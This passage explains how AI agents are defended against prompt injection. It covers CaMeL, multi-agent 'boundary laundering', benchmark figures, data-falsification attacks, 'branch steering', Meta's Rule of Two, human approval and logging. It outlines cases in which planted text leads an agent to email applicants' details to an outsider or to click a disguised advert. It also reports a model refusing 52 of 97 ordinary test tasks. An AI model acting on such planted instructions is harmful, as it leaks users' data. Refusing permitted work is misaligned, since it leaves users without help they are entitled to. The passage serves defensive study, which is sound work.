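CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and program-writing patterns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it separates an agent's choice of actions from the data it handles. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to refund the order she complained about by email:

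1. A planning model reads Dana's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails, and writes a short Python program for the task.
2. The program fetches Dana's email and passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the order number.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, so it marks the order number as coming from an email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the shop's policy, which might allow a refund on an emailed order number only if the order is Dana's.

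Peters-Gill and colleagues call the result control-flow integrity. Hostile text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step that the planning model did not write.

The guarantee covers one agent, and many products now use several. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a coworker on Slack. The applicants' database contained planted text, which the first agent returned as data without acting on it. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its instruction to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's words and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

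The researchers call this failure "boundary laundering". They prove that if agents can put tool results into their instructions to one another, any group of two or more agents with an untrusted source will break the guarantee for some request. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

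### What the protection costs

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, Slack and travel applications, with attacks planted in the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models under each form of protection. They measured usefulness on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks.

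| Protection | Successful attacks, average | Tasks completed, compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points lower |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points lower |

Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all the successful attacks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered scores by 13.4 points instead of 21.6, probably because these models write better programs.

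Another comparison suggests that CaMeL interferes much more with normal use. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but let slightly more attacks through. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter and had an interest in the outcome. To set up CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's results, because the planning model writes code to handle those results before it receives any.

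A score of zero applies only to the attacks in the test, most of which try to give the agent instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsify data instead. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without protection, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation of the two models, and 23.1% when CaMeL also applied its policies. The quarantined model had extracted wrong values, and the program then used them as planned. In the shop, such an attack might produce the wrong order number, so the ownership check is worth keeping even with CaMeL.

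Several newer systems give up some protection for more usefulness. Progent and DRIFT limit an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Ma, Li and colleagues attacked these systems with text they revised after each failure. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, they succeeded 6.4% of the time against DRIFT and 7.7% against Progent. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 percentage points on that model and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

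### Tasks these designs cannot do

Most of the lost tasks require an agent to read something before it can choose its next step. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem can call another tool, but CaMeL's program can follow only the branches that the planning model wrote in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw agents request data for one period, receive data for another and continue, because the program did not check for the mismatch.

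Ma, Li and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user leaves open. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open. When the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file determines the amount and payee. When the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, the list's author chooses the actions. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests of the third kind and at most 63.9% on the others. The designs that restrict an agent's actions protect it on such requests by refusing much of what the user asked for.

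Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at every step, since the planning model cannot predict with certainty what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs with a branch for each likely situation. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

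The protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. The agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks used for that figure (28%) on its first attempt. The first-attempt rate matters more to a customer who wants something done once.

Attackers could also exploit the branches. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the model that read the screen classified it as a real one. The program already had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Their cross-checks between models and page data did not reliably stop it, and raised token use to as much as 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

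### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test than a formal design. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta's examples each restrict a different property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to its user's details, so it needs confirmation before booking and may open only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only material from approved authors. An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its outside connections before it opens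 internal files.

The shop could use one session to read the mailbox and another to handle orders and refunds. The first would pass the second only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. If it passed on a written summary instead, the stranger's words could enter the second session, as they did in the experiment with Julie's summary.

Even then, the second session would have all three properties, because it would read Dana's chat messages and the shop cannot assume that every customer is honest. The rule accepts a reliable check in place of a person's approval, and the refund service's checks could reasonably count as one because they do not depend on the conversation.

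Willison objects that the rule treats an agent as safe if it reads untrustworthy input and can change things but has no access to private data. Such an agent can still do harm: one that reads product reviews and can post to a shop's public page could publish a stranger's insults under the shop's name. Meta says that the rule targets the most serious consequences and does not replace least privilege.

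### Human approval

Meta and Beurer-Kellner et al. both accept human approval as a safeguard but warn that people may approve things without reading them. Beurer-Kellner et al. describe tired or overloaded reviewers as a safety risk in themselves.

Human approval works better when there are fewer requests to check. If the shop makes 400 refunds a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes three hours and 20 minutes. Nearly all will be genuine, so the employee will soon expect every request to be. If only the 20 refunds above $100 need approval, the work takes ten minutes and each request is unusual enough to deserve attention. The code's checks and a daily limit would have to cover the other 380.

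The reviewer also needs to see the right information. In Snyk's AWS demonstration, the developer was expected to approve a command because its beginning looked right. A refund screen should show the order, amount and receiving card from the shop's own records rather than rely on the model's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced. This is harder for an email assistant, because a draft can contain stolen data in characters that the screen does not display. A user listening to the draft on a smartwatch would have even less chance of noticing the data.

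Who approves an action also matters. Asking Dana to confirm that she wants a refund protects her from a stranger's email, but it doesn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer.

### Logs and the Agent Control Standard

Natanzi and Tang include transaction logs among the defences for agents, along with least privilege, sandboxes and human approval. A log can show what happened in an attack and which changes to reverse, but it does not stop the attack. The shop's log should record the arguments and result of every tool call, the credential it used, and the sources of all the text in the context window at the time. An investigator could then see that a refund request came just after the assistant had read a stranger's email.

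Such a log would contain customers' emails and addresses, so the shop has to delete old entries and restrict who can read the log. It also has to keep secrets out of the log, which LiteLLM failed to do when it logged callers' keys.

Some products check an agent's actions as they happen instead of recording them for later. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite Adrian, which monitors tool calls and their arguments and can intervene before the calls run. Such a monitor can apply fixed rules or use another model to judge each call, but only fixed rules avoid the weaknesses of a filter.

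In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. Its earlier guidance mostly listed risks for developers to consider, while the standard is meant to help them enforce limits while an agent is running. A shared standard could spare each company from inventing its own controls, but the announcement gives no evidence of how well this one works. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's top ten list, said in the announcement that security should start by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

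### The case for waiting for better models

Some developers hope that better models will make the restrictive designs unnecessary. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added protection, so adding CaMeL would have made it less useful with no measurable gain in security. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner's comment on Meta's rule of the same name, says that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed. Meta's rule itself applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection".

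Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's score, because the attacks were not adapted to the model. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. They point to computer vision, where researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop small changes to an image from fooling a model. Brodt and colleagues likewise write that prompt injection "isn't something we can fix in current LLM technology".

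A cautious model can also be less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, even though no attack was present. The researchers suspect the model recognised AgentDojo, a well-known security test, so it may refuse much less in normal use.

Better models resist more attacks, which reduces the need for a design like CaMeL, but they also lose less usefulness under it. Foerster and colleagues found that their agent's success depended mainly on how well the planning model reasoned, so they expect this loss to keep shrinking.

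The disagreement matters mainly for restrictions with serious drawbacks. An ownership check doesn't inconvenience an honest customer, and it would be necessary even if nobody could fool the model, because the model could still make a mistake. CaMeL is easier to justify for an assistant that can move large sums of money than for one that only searches help pages.

How much users lose also depends on how predictable their requests are. The shop knows most of what its customers will ask for, so it can build a fixed path for refunds that excludes little more than the occasional unusual request. Dana might have to choose her order from a list instead of describing the kettle. But a fixed path would defeat most of the purpose of a personal assistant meant to work through someone's inbox and do whatever each message requires.
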